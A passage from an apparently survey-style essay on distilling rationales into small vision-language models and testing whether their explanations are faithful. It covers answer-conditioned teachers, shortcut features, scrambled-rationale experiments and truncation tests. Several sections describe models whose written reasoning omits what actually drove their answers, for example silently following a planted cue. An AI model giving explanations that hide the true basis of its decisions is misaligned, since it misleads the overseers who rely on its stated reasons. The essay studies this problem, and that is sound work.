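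In *Beneath the Surface*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the approach to classify memes as harmful or harmless. Their teacher, a text-only language model, received the meme's text, a machine-written caption in place of the image, and the correct label. They prompted it to explain the label without stating it. Lin and colleagues argue that supplying the label reduces hallucination by steering the teacher away from invalid rationales. The label does rule out rationales for the wrong class, but a teacher that has to justify "harmful" from a one-line caption may infer more about the image than the caption supports.

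### Two gaps between the teacher's reasons and the student's decision

A student model's rationales may be unfaithful even if it learned them from a capable teacher. The teacher's rationale may not describe what the teacher's answer depended on, and the student may reach its answers in a way that its own rationale does not describe.

Answer-conditioning makes the gap between the teacher's rationale and the actual cause of its answer as wide as it can be. GPT-4.1 answered "porosity" because the word was in its prompt, so a faithful rationale would cite the prompt and not the dark spots. If a teacher has to find the label itself, its rationale could be faithful, though it may also misdescribe how the teacher found the label.

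Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't matter why GPT-4.1 wrote "porosity", as long as the description is true and fits the image, and the student learns to use it. A medical textbook also explains diagnoses that its author already knew, and students learn to diagnose from it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for the method depend on what the student learns.

A little probability shows what the student would learn if training went perfectly. Let $q(r \mid x, y)$ be the teacher's probability of writing rationale $r$ for image $x$ when given label $y$, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability of each label for such an image in the training data. The student never receives the label before it writes. Its best possible imitation of the teacher's texts is therefore

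$$p^*(r \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, q(r \mid x, y).$$

The formula is a mixture of the justifications the teacher would give for each possible label, weighted by how likely that label is. In the skin example, a ruler raises $P(\text{melanoma} \mid x)$, so the perfect student writes melanoma rationales more often for photographs with rulers. These rationales mention borders because the teacher's did.

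One simple way for the student to produce this mixture is to guess the label from whatever predicts it, including the ruler, and then write the teacher's justification for that guess. It could also inspect the border. The formula describes only the finished texts, so we can't use it to determine which method the student uses. But giving the teacher the answer can make the first method more likely. If a teacher that has read "melanoma" tends to call a nearly smooth border irregular, the phrase "irregular border" matches the label more closely than it matches the border. A student that bases the phrase on the ruler may then imitate the teacher better than one that looks at the border.

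### What the imitation loss leaves undetermined

In the rationale-first arrangement, the label term of the loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$. Training evaluates this term only on the triples in the dataset, where every rationale already supports its label.

Let $c(r)$ be the class that a rationale argues for. Under answer-conditioning, $c(r_i) = y_i$ for every training example $i$, at least if the teacher follows instructions. Let $f(x)$ be any rule that gets the labels right on the training images without using the rationale. It could rely on the defect itself, on a stain on the conveyor belt, or on memory of 24 pictures. Now consider a family of students that divide their reliance between the rationale and the image:

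$$p_\lambda(y \mid x, r) = \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[y = c(r)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[y = f(x)], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A student with $\lambda = 1$ takes its answer entirely from the rationale, and a student with $\lambda = 0$ takes it entirely from the image. On every training example, both terms pick the same label, so $p_\lambda(y_i \mid x_i, r_i) = 1$ and the loss is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$. If these students also write the same rationales, their total loss is identical.

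If someone attached the porosity rationale to an X-ray of a cracked weld, the student with $\lambda = 1$ would answer "porosity" and the student with $\lambda = 0$ would answer "crack". The training data contain no such pair, because the teacher always justifies the label it receives. SCOTT, a method for text-only models, adds rationales for wrong answers for this reason. Even a million images with matching rationales and labels would not distinguish a good image classifier from a good reader of rationales, though they would make it harder to find a rule $f$ by memory alone.

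Real training does not start at zero loss, which probably matters because the student has no reliable rule for the images early on. But it sees the teacher's rationale when it predicts the label, and the rationale always points to the right answer. Reading the rationale is therefore easier to learn than interpreting the image. As a result, many students may end up with a high $\lambda$, so that changing their rationales changes their answers, which seems to be what the developer wanted.

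### When the rationale contains the decision

This causes a problem at test time, when the student has to write the rationale itself. As with the explanations in LiteMedCoT-VL that end by naming the correct option, the student chooses the class somewhere within the rationale, and only the text before that point can influence the choice. If the student begins with "This weld shows porosity, as the dark rounded spots indicate", it has named the class before mentioning the spots, so its description of them can't influence the choice. The output still has a paragraph of reasons before the label, but the reasons come after the class has been chosen, as they do in an answer-first output.

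Explanations written by people who know the answer often reveal it. In the dataset that Rajani and colleagues collected, 58% of the explanations contained the correct answer. A classifier given these human explanations and the three answer choices, but not the question, was right 84.5% of the time. Adding the question raised that to 89.8%. A classifier given the question but no explanation reached only 63.8%, so the explanations were more useful than the questions for predicting the answer. Rajani and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason and present it as an upper bound.

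Lin and colleagues forbade the teacher to name the label, which removes the most obvious giveaway. It can't remove all of them, because an explanation of why a meme is harmful has to imply that it is. One of the student's rationales calls a meme "highly offensive and discriminatory", which reveals the label as clearly as the word "harmful" would. In a rationale about welds, the giveaway might be the first mention of rounded spots. The student could have observed the spots, or it could have already chosen a paragraph about porosity for other reasons and mentioned them because that paragraph begins with them.

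### Could a weak student need its reasons?

The best reply to this argument is that a small model may not be able to get the answer without using its rationale. Every student in the family above could use a rule $f$ that needs only the image. If the student can't learn such a rule, a low $\lambda$ reduces accuracy, and training will push the student to use what it writes.

This is plausible for some tasks. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J to add numbers of up to five digits. It reached 89.5% accuracy when trained on rationales that worked through the digits and carries, and 76.3% when trained on answers alone. Long addition has intermediate results, and writing them down lets a model use them in later steps.

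Image classification often has no obvious equivalent of the carry. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Explainable Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict from five seconds of dashcam video whether a crash was imminent. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 84.7% accuracy when it first analysed the scene in writing and 83.2% when asked for a prediction directly. The model could evidently achieve most of its accuracy without a written analysis, though it could still have relied on the analysis when it wrote one.

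Even if a student's answer depends on its rationale, the rationale may not be faithful, because the ruler in the image could still be causing the student to write "irregular border".

### When one model decides and another explains

An answer-conditioned teacher explains a decision from another source, such as a biopsy or a factory inspector. Some systems keep this arrangement after training, with one model classifying the image and a VLM explaining the result.

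If the VLM gets only the image and the verdict, its explanation cannot be specific to the classifier. Suppose two skin classifiers label the same photograph as melanoma, one because of a ruler in the image and the other because of the lesion's border. The VLM receives the same input in both cases, so it has the same probability of writing any given explanation. If it writes that the border is irregular, that explanation is wrong for the classifier that relied on the ruler. A better VLM would not help, because its input would still lack the information that distinguishes the two classifiers.

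In an early case, *Explain Yourself!* used BERT to choose the answers and GPT to write the explanations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that in the rationalization version, GPT's only link to BERT was the answer it received. GPT may not have used even that, because its explanations were nearly identical when it did not get the answer.

Recent image and video systems differ in which model writes the explanation and what that model receives. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) and *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) present systems that detect images made or altered by AI. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents one that predicts traffic accidents. The table compares these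 systems with the meme and collision systems.

| Work | What decides | What writes the explanation | What the writer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | A detector built on DINOv3, a vision model without language | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The image, the verdict and four vectors computed from the detector's features |
| *EviDet* | Another detector built on DINOv3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | The detector's features, the verdict and a map of the regions that support it |
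| Guan and colleagues | A small network that compares video features with accident reports | GPT-4o | The scene, the prediction and a list of factors from accident reports |
| Lin and colleagues | A small T5-based model after training on labels | The same model before training on labels | The meme |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, distilled from a larger VLM | The same model | The video |

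#### Detectors of AI-generated images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained one pipeline to both detect fake images and explain its verdicts, and it scored an AUC of 93.4 on images from generators it had not trained on. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks fakes above real images. When they finished the detector and locked it before training the explainer, the AUC was 97.4, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs. Locking the detector keeps explanation training from damaging the verdict, but it also means that the explanation has no influence on the verdict.

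The score measures how similar an explanation is to a reference text. On the validation images, an explainer given only the image and the verdict scored 69.1, and adding the four vectors raised this to 72.1. Using vectors from the wrong images lowered the score to 68.9, so the vectors carry information specific to each image. Adding the correct vectors helped more on two test sets, where scores rose by 4.5 and 4.0 points. Still, an explainer can achieve most of its similarity score without any information about the detector beyond its verdict.

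The vectors also don't necessarily show what the classifier relied on. A separate module computes them from the same visual features and is trained to match the reference explanations, so it can pick up information that the classifier ignores. In one published example, the explanation for a picture of a horse with a neon-blue tail points to the tail. Anyone who knew that the picture was fake would do the same. The detector may have reacted to the tail, or to faint traces of digital resizing that no reader could see. Giakoumoglou and colleagues state that their method does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026) also gives a VLM the binary decision of a separate detector and has it explain that decision afterwards.

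*EviDet* argues that training on labels teaches a detector what to output but not what evidence to use, so the detector may rely on position, subject matter or file format. Its detector divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and scores each one for how strongly it suggests a fake. During training, the researchers suppress the features of some patches and penalise the detector unless its verdict depends on the high-scoring patches.

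Removing the high-scoring patches from an image lowered the finished detector's confidence that the image was fake by 0.788 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing random patches lowered it by only 0.054. Keeping only the high-scoring patches lowered it by just 0.065. When the map came from a detector without the special training, removing the patches it highlighted lowered confidence by 0.040, less than random removal did. These results are evidence of what the verdict depends on, which comparisons with reference texts cannot provide.

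It is evidence about the map, though, and the VLM still has to put the map into words. A decoding method that favours words supported by the map lowered the hallucination rate from 0.73 to 0.54 on a test that compares the text with flaws people had marked in the images. Over half of what the explainer pointed to was therefore still unsupported by the human annotations. The test also measures whether the explanation is grounded, so a sentence could name a real flaw in a patch that the detector relied on and still be wrong about what in that patch mattered.

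#### Accidents, memes and collisions

Guan and colleagues' accident-prediction system most resembles the case of the two skin classifiers. In one published alert, GPT-4o warns of a motorcycle on the right that could cause a side collision if it swerves. The network that predicted the accident uses features of the whole scene and does not detect individual objects. GPT-4o can detect the motorcycle on its own, so the advice may be excellent, but nothing in the alert shows that the predictor responded to the motorcycle. Guan and colleagues nevertheless present the alerts as making the algorithm's decisions more transparent.

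Lin and colleagues train their student on memes in two stages, first to write rationales and then to output only a label. The rationales they print come from the student after the first stage, while the predictions come from the student after the second. In one example, the rationale describes a harmless meme about Jimmy Carter as offensive to him, and the final model wrongly labels the meme harmful. Lin and colleagues say that the faulty reasoning led to the faulty prediction, but the final model did not receive that rationale as input. The two errors could have a common cause in the shared weights, though a rationale from an earlier version of the model does not establish one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge the quality of the reasoning only qualitatively.

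Removing their rationale training lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.4 to 4.0 points across three datasets. As with LiteMedCoT-VL, the student benefited from being trained to write explanations, but answered without one.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues criticise systems that use a VLM only to justify another model's output. Their own VLM makes the prediction and explains it, so the written analysis can at least influence the prediction. They also train the 2-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's internal states at all 28 layers, as well as its text. The student averaged 82.4% with this training and 75.1% without it, so it may have learned more of the teacher's way of processing a video than text alone would convey.

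The researchers produced the reasons in the training data without analyzing the videos. For clips that precede a crash, they put the recorded cause of the crash into a template, and LLaMA3-8B, a text-only model, polished the wording. For normal driving, LLaMA3-8B wrote descriptions of safe scenes. A manual check of 800 descriptions found no critical factual errors, so the texts were mostly compatible with the videos. But a description of dry roads and steady traffic can fit many videos without identifying what makes any of them safe.

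The data may also contain a shortcut like the ruler. All the crash clips came from one dataset and all the normal clips from another, so any consistent difference between the two, such as compression or camera type, would predict the label, and no rationale in the training data would mention it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues processed all clips the same way and checked that both sources covered similar roads, weather and lighting. In another experiment with the larger model, they counted a clip as dangerous only if the car carrying the camera was about to crash, which put clips from the crash dataset in both classes. Accuracy rose to 91.7%, so that model could not have relied on the source alone. They did not repeat the experiment with the distilled student, and they acknowledge that their explanations rest mainly on the model's own descriptions of its decisions.

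## Training experiments: what the rationale contributes to accuracy

Several of the students described so far scored higher after training on rationales, even though they wrote none when answering the test questions. To find out what the rationales contributed, researchers shuffle their words, blank some out, swap in unrelated text or move the rationale to the other side of the label, then train a new student on the result. If the new student is as accurate as one trained on the original rationales, the gain didn't depend on what the change removed.

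### The same reasons before and after the label

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran the most thorough experiments of this kind, all with text-only models. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer, so its rationales were answer-conditioned. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The test sets were CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options per question), OpenbookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities, two options). The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in percent.

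| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens from the rationale | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

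Rationales improved accuracy whether they came before or after the label, but they helped more after it. This held for all nine combinations of student and dataset, with answer-first training ahead by 0.6 to 9.0 points.

An answer-first student gives its label before it writes any reasons, so its accuracy gain must come from how training changed its weights. Rationales can therefore work as an extra training signal, even without reasoning at test time.

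Wadhwa and colleagues also estimated GPT-2's most likely answer at each layer, using questions that all versions of the student got right. In 80% of these, the answer-first student gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The rationale-first student reached the same point at about layer 39, and the student trained on labels alone at layer 44. Answer-first training seems to make the label available in earlier layers, before the student has written anything.

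Rationales also give rationale-first students more steps of computation before they answer. To test whether the extra steps alone were enough, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the label. As the number of tokens increased, accuracy rose, levelled off at around 11 and later declined. It never matched the accuracy of a student trained on real rationales, so some of the gain came from the rationales' content.

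### Scrambled reasons

One QuaRel question describes hiring a pitcher and asks whether (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder could throw a baseball faster. The teacher wrote that the answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds. In the shuffling experiment, the student trained on the same words in a scrambled order.

Training on jumbled rationales lowered the accuracy of answer-first students by at most 3.0 points, and all nine still beat the students trained on labels alone. If such a student continued after its label, it would presumably write a jumble, yet it answers almost as well as a student that writes its explanations in sentences. Very little of what these students gained from the rationales depended on a readable argument.

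Garbled rationales sharply reduced the accuracy of students that write the rationale before the answer. GPT-2, for example, fell from 67.2% to 34.6% on CommonsenseQA. The rationale therefore matters when it comes first, because a student that ignored it and answered from the question alone would have kept its accuracy.

It is less clear that the students had been *reasoning* with the text. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, but the three students scored 32.9%, 45.3% and 20.5%, most likely because they often failed to give a valid answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar failure when they masked words instead of shuffling them, with rationale-first students writing mask tokens until they reached the output limit.

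The position of the answer might also explain the collapse. The teacher's rationale for the baseball question begins by naming the answer's letter, and shuffling moves that letter to an arbitrary position. A student that had learned to copy the letter would have to produce it among scrambled words, with no cue for when to choose an answer. Losing that cue would cause the same collapse even if the student had never used the reasons in the rationale.

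*Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports an experiment that involved no training. The researchers began a Qwen2.5 model's replies to 50 questions about photographs with text of their choosing, then recorded which option the model favoured. The model got 30 right when the text was a full rationale and 38 when it was only an answer the model had given earlier. It followed that suggested answer all 50 times, including when the answer was wrong. When the researchers removed the answer from the rationale, the model got 1 right. That doesn't prove the remaining text was useless in general, but a rationale can clearly raise accuracy by stating an answer.

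Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, gave text-only reasoning models chains of thought with the lines in random order and all ordinary language removed, and the models still reached 83% accuracy. But a model had written those chains in order before they were shuffled. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models had to generate the shuffled text themselves, which is probably harder.

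### Which words carry the gain

In the masking experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens. Masking up to about 20% did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. Beyond 40%, rationale-first students declined quickly, and at 60% they did worse than students trained without rationales. Answer-first students kept some of their advantage until more than 60% of the tokens were gone, then fell to the label-only level.

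A few well-chosen words might therefore be enough. To find them, the researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to a model's output. They applied it to a rationale-first GPT-2 and kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each rationale, out of an average of 36. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw", "baseball", "faster" and the letter B. Answer-first students trained on these fragments did about as well as students trained on full rationales, and GPT-2 did 4.6 points better with the fragments on OpenbookQA. Shuffling the fragments made almost no difference.

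The words do have to come from the rationale. When Wadhwa and colleagues instead used the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer, accuracy stayed near the label-only level. They suggest that the useful tokens connect the question to the answer. For example, "strength" connects the bodybuilder to the fast pitch, but synonyms for "bodybuilder" would not.

They also paid people to mark the words in about 2,000 QuaRel rationales that were needed to answer the question. GPT-2 scored 67.1% when trained on these words and 71.3% when trained on those the gradient method chose, so the words that looked important to readers were not the ones that helped the student most. The annotators left out about 40% of the words the gradient method chose and may therefore have marked too few. Wadhwa and colleagues also caution that a different annotation task could have given another result.

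Something similar could happen with the weld images. Training on "porosity" together with "small", "dark" and "rounded" might push a student towards features that separate gas pockets from cracks, even if the words came in no particular order. The student would then classify new welds more accurately without having to reason from spots to gas to porosity.

### Tasks where rationales lower accuracy

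Results on commonsense questions may overstate how much rationales help. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, another text-only model, on 18 datasets, once with labels alone and once with rationales before the labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. With rationales, accuracy rose by more than 40 points on each of four arithmetic datasets and also rose on two sets of science exam questions. It fell on 11 of the other 12 datasets, which include sorting product reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic.

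Zhu and colleagues found that the gain depended on how hard the task was for the model. With accuracies written as fractions, their fitted line is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rationales}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{labels}} \approx 0.673 - 0.803\,\text{Acc}_{\text{labels}}.$$

(Their printed equation has a plus sign before the 0.803, but their plot shows larger gains at lower accuracies, which requires a minus.) The line crosses zero where label-only accuracy is about 84%. On easier tasks than that, it predicts that rationales will do harm. Part of this relationship is built in, because label-only accuracy appears on both sides of the equation. Moving it to the right leaves

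$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rationales}} \approx 0.673 + 0.197\,\text{Acc}_{\text{labels}},$$

which means that models trained on rationales scored in a fairly narrow band whatever the task. That is a great help in arithmetic, where labels alone teach the model little, and a handicap in a classification task that labels teach well.

The wording of the rationales seems to cause the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with blank tokens on three of the tasks, accuracy returned to the label-only level. They also read 100 cases in which the model trained on rationales was wrong and the model trained on labels was right. In 75 the rationale was illogical or irrelevant, and in 23 it restated the question. In one case, the rationale focused on a company's decision to postpone a conference, and the model classified a technology story as business. The answer contradicted the reasoning in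 only 2 of the 100. The rationales appear to have led these models away from correct answers they could have given directly, which suggests that their answers did depend on their rationales.

The "reliability" that Zhu and colleagues measured is calibration: among answers a model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. They sampled ten replies to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. After sorting $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, they computed the expected calibration error,

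$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Models trained on rationales had a lower calibration error than models trained on labels for 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without. Well-calibrated confidence scores are useful because a clinic can send the doubtful cases to a doctor. But calibration error is calculated only from the answers and their confidence scores, so two models that match on both would have the same error even if one wrote its rationales at random.

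### Experiments on small VLMs

There is less evidence on images. Researchers have changed the order of rationale and answer, removed the rationales, and replaced them with other text. But nobody appears to have trained a small VLM on rationales with shuffled or partly masked words, so the most informative results of Wadhwa and colleagues have not been tested on images.

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), Liang, Rippe and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) compared giving the rationale before the answer with giving it after. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on every example in both orders, then prompted for each order separately. The task closest to classification was e-SNLI-VE, in which the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it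 open. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the rationales for this dataset after seeing the correct labels, whereas people wrote those for one of the other datasets. Both trained models scored 1.0 to 5.0 F1 points higher on all three labels when they gave the answer first.

Whether the model wrote its reasons or its answer first mattered far more before training. On contradictions, the untrained Qwen model scored 79.2 with reasons first and 52.1 with the answer first. After training, it scored 87.4 with reasons first and 88.4 with the answer first. The simplest explanation is that the model at first needed to write something before it could spot a contradiction, and then learned to spot it directly. But Liang and colleagues did not train a model on labels alone, so their results can't separate what the rationales taught from what the labels taught.

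They also treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness, because they expect order to hardly matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning. This inference is wrong because a model that ignores its rationale will also give the same answer in either order and earn a perfect score. In their own data, the untrained LLaVA came close to this on a test of matching captions to images, where it chose the first image almost every time. When the second image was correct, its accuracy was 0.8% in both orders, and its consistency was 98.7%.

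Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) report the small-VLM result that most resembles the answer-first finding in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*. They trained InternVL2-2B to answer multiple-choice questions about film clips, using 900 examples and rationales of at most 20 tokens from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that was given the answers. Putting the rationales before the answers made the student worse and biased it toward option E, though they give no accuracy for this version. The student did better with rationales after the answers than with labels alone. Replacing the rationales with unrelated text lowered accuracy to 28.0%, below the untrained model's 30.3%.

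Singh and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in the rationales produced the gain. But unrelated text removes every word about the clip as well as the reasoning, and in the text-only experiments the right words were enough in any order, so the words alone may explain the gain. In their table, for two of the three ways of choosing training examples, adding rationales raised overall accuracy and nine of the ten category scores by exactly 1.50 points. Measured gains are rarely this uniform, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

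*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* trained four small VLMs to judge whether an image is persuasive for a given message, which is a true image classification task. It compared training with rationales to training on labels alone. The table shows its results alongside those of Singh and colleagues.

| Work | Student | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (balanced accuracy) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 75.1 |
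| | Phi-3.5-Vision | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Singh and colleagues (accuracy) | InternVL2-2B | 36.3 | 38.3 |

On the persuasion task, the students had about 5,700 rationales for 823 training images, and only Gemma gained more than about a point. Five comparisons across two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they give a developer little reason to expect large gains in classification from rationales.

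The persuasion study also prompted its students trained only on labels to write a rationale before answering, and their balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Students trained on rationales could explain first without that drop. In this study, then, rationale training produced models that could explain their answers with little or no loss of accuracy, which is useful only if the explanations are worth reading.

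It is harder to tell how much the prose matters. *BIRD* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, slightly above the small range, on questions about charts and medical images, with rationales rewritten to include evidence against a tempting wrong answer. Appending the same evidence without the rewriting lowered the average score by only 0.4 points. That fits the text-only results, in which the information mattered more than its arrangement.

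### What an auditor can do with an accuracy gain

Suppose a supplier tells a clinic that training on rationales raised its melanoma classifier's accuracy from 84% to 88%. An auditor should first ask how the comparison model was trained. In Rao's factory experiments, only one task showed a clear gain, and on that task repeating the bare labels did as well as adding rationales. The auditor should also ask where the test photographs came from. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels alone to detect harmful memes. Its F1 score was 91.6 on memes from the collection it had trained on but averaged 59.6 on three other collections. Rulers in a clinic's photographs could inflate a melanoma classifier's score in the same way if the training and test images both came from that clinic.

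If the comparison is fair and the photographs come from other clinics, the gain shows that the teacher's text contained something useful for classification. The auditor then needs to know what the student wrote during the test, and in what order. If it wrote the label first, or only the label, none of its answers depended on a written reason. Training another student on scrambled rationales would be an easy further check. If that student also reaches 88%, the supplier can't credit the gain to coherent reasoning.

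If a student model that writes its rationale before its answer loses accuracy when trained on scrambled rationales, its answers probably depend on the rationales it writes. However, a process that those rationales don't describe could still determine what they say.

A student could report its reasons faithfully and still classify no better than one that reports none, so the lack of an accuracy gain isn't evidence that the explanations are unfaithful. In the persuasion study, the untrained models were much less accurate than the trained ones, but their confidence was more likely, on average, to fall when the researchers edited out the parts of the image that the models had cited as evidence.

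## Editing the rationale: does the answer follow

The training experiments compare one student with another. To test whether a particular student uses its rationale to reach its answer, a researcher can edit the rationale and ask for the answer again. Suppose the skin student writes that the border is irregular and answers "melanoma". The researcher changes "irregular" to "smooth", leaves the photograph alone, and checks whether the answer changes to "harmless". The training loss can't show whether the student uses its rationale, because the loss can be the same either way.

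These edits measure mediation, which is the answer's causal dependence on the written rationale. A student that answers before writing its rationale has no such dependence, so the tests apply only to models that write the rationale first.

### Four kinds of edit

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised the tests that most later work builds on. They sampled 100 rationales per question from a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

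| Edit | Procedure | Expected result if the model uses its stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the rationale off after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer | The answer often changes when sentences are missing |
| Inserted mistake | Replace one sentence with a wrong version, let the model write the rest, then ask for the answer | The answer often changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening sentences and let the model continue | Accuracy stays the same |
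| Filler | Replace the whole rationale with dots | The accuracy gained from the rationale disappears |

The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Averaged over all cutting points, truncating the rationale changed the answer in about 44% of cases on AQuA and 2% on the easiest science questions. Inserting mistakes changed it in 52% and 7% of cases, respectively. The model scored 96% on those easy questions with or without a rationale, so it rarely needed one to answer them correctly.

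A rationale can also affect answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, rationales raised accuracy by one point. Yet truncating them changed more answers there than on any other task except AQuA.

Paraphrasing the rationale hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that its exact wording did not carry hidden information useful to the model. Replacing the rationale with dots worked no better than omitting it, so extra computation alone did not help. Wadhwa and colleagues found some gain from meaningless tokens, but they had trained their student models to produce them.

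Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening sentences because the model almost always stated its answer at the end, and a full paraphrase would have kept that answer. The answer's position also complicates the truncation test. Their sample rationale for an algebra problem ends with choice (D), so cutting the last sentence removes the answer along with the last piece of reasoning. A student that only copies the answer from its rationale would therefore appear to depend on the reasoning there.

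They also compared models of different sizes by how often writing a rationale changed the answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the rationale mattered less as the models got larger and the sums got easier. But small VLMs won't necessarily rely more on their rationales, because on six of the tasks the effect peaked at 13 billion parameters and was weaker in smaller models, which gained little or nothing from rationales. The effect probably depends on how hard the task is for the model, so a small student would have little need for its rationale on a classification task that is easy for it.

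Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and warn that no test is conclusive. They could not independently observe the model's reasoning, so they could not check the tests against it.

### Confidence after each step

Truncation, as described so far, registers only a change of answer. A model may become much more or less sure without changing its answer, and a confidence trajectory records this. If $P$ is the prompt, $r_1,\dots,r_N$ are the steps of the rationale and $A$ is the final answer, the trajectory consists of the values

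$$c_i = p_\theta(A \mid P, r_1,\dots,r_i), \qquad i = 0,\dots,N.$$

Suppose the skin student writes three sentences and then answers "melanoma", and we measure its probability for melanoma before the first sentence and after each one. If the values are 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, the answer was nearly fixed before the student wrote anything. If they are 0.50, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.98, the text probably contributed. A flat trajectory doesn't prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because the student could be accurately describing a decision it has already made.

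In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to eight text-only models, using five sets of questions, mostly on commonsense and analytical reasoning. Three of the models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, were distilled by training on the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The others were either instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) or reasoning-trained (trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length).

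The distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases after writing a chain of thought, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning-trained models. The distilled models often corrected a mistake this way, and their confidence typically rose during the chain, often with a sharp jump near the end. The confidence of instruction-tuned models mostly stayed flat, except on hard questions.

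Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole chain, but the jump would also appear if the last step contained the answer. The 65% figure also depends on the quality of the first answer. A model trained on long reasoning before every answer has had little practice at answering immediately, and the distilled models were much less certain at the start. Part of the figure may therefore reflect poor first guesses under an unfamiliar instruction. A VLM trained only on rationale-first texts would have the same disadvantage.

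Another difference is that the DeepSeek-R1 students learned from long reasoning that the teacher wrote while working toward an answer, whereas many small VLMs learn from a short paragraph written by a teacher that already had the label. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning may have taught the students useful procedures.

The researchers also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. In some cases, a distilled model switched to the suggested answer without acknowledging the cue's influence. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, confidence in that answer often rose as the chain went on, although one would expect it to be high from the start and the chain to play no part. The written reasoning steered these models towards the suggested answer while omitting the reason for the switch. By contrast, the confidence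 of QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model, stayed high and flat even when it openly credited the cue.

### Distilled models against their own base family

A fairer test of distillation compares models that share an architecture. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models, pairing Qwen2.5 at three sizes with the versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They asked whether a model settles on an answer internally at the same point as the answer appears in its text.

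To estimate the internal answer, they used the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's hidden state into probabilities over words. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the model is committed at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_t$ be 1 if the correct answer has appeared in the text by then. Their alignment score is the share of steps at which the two agree:

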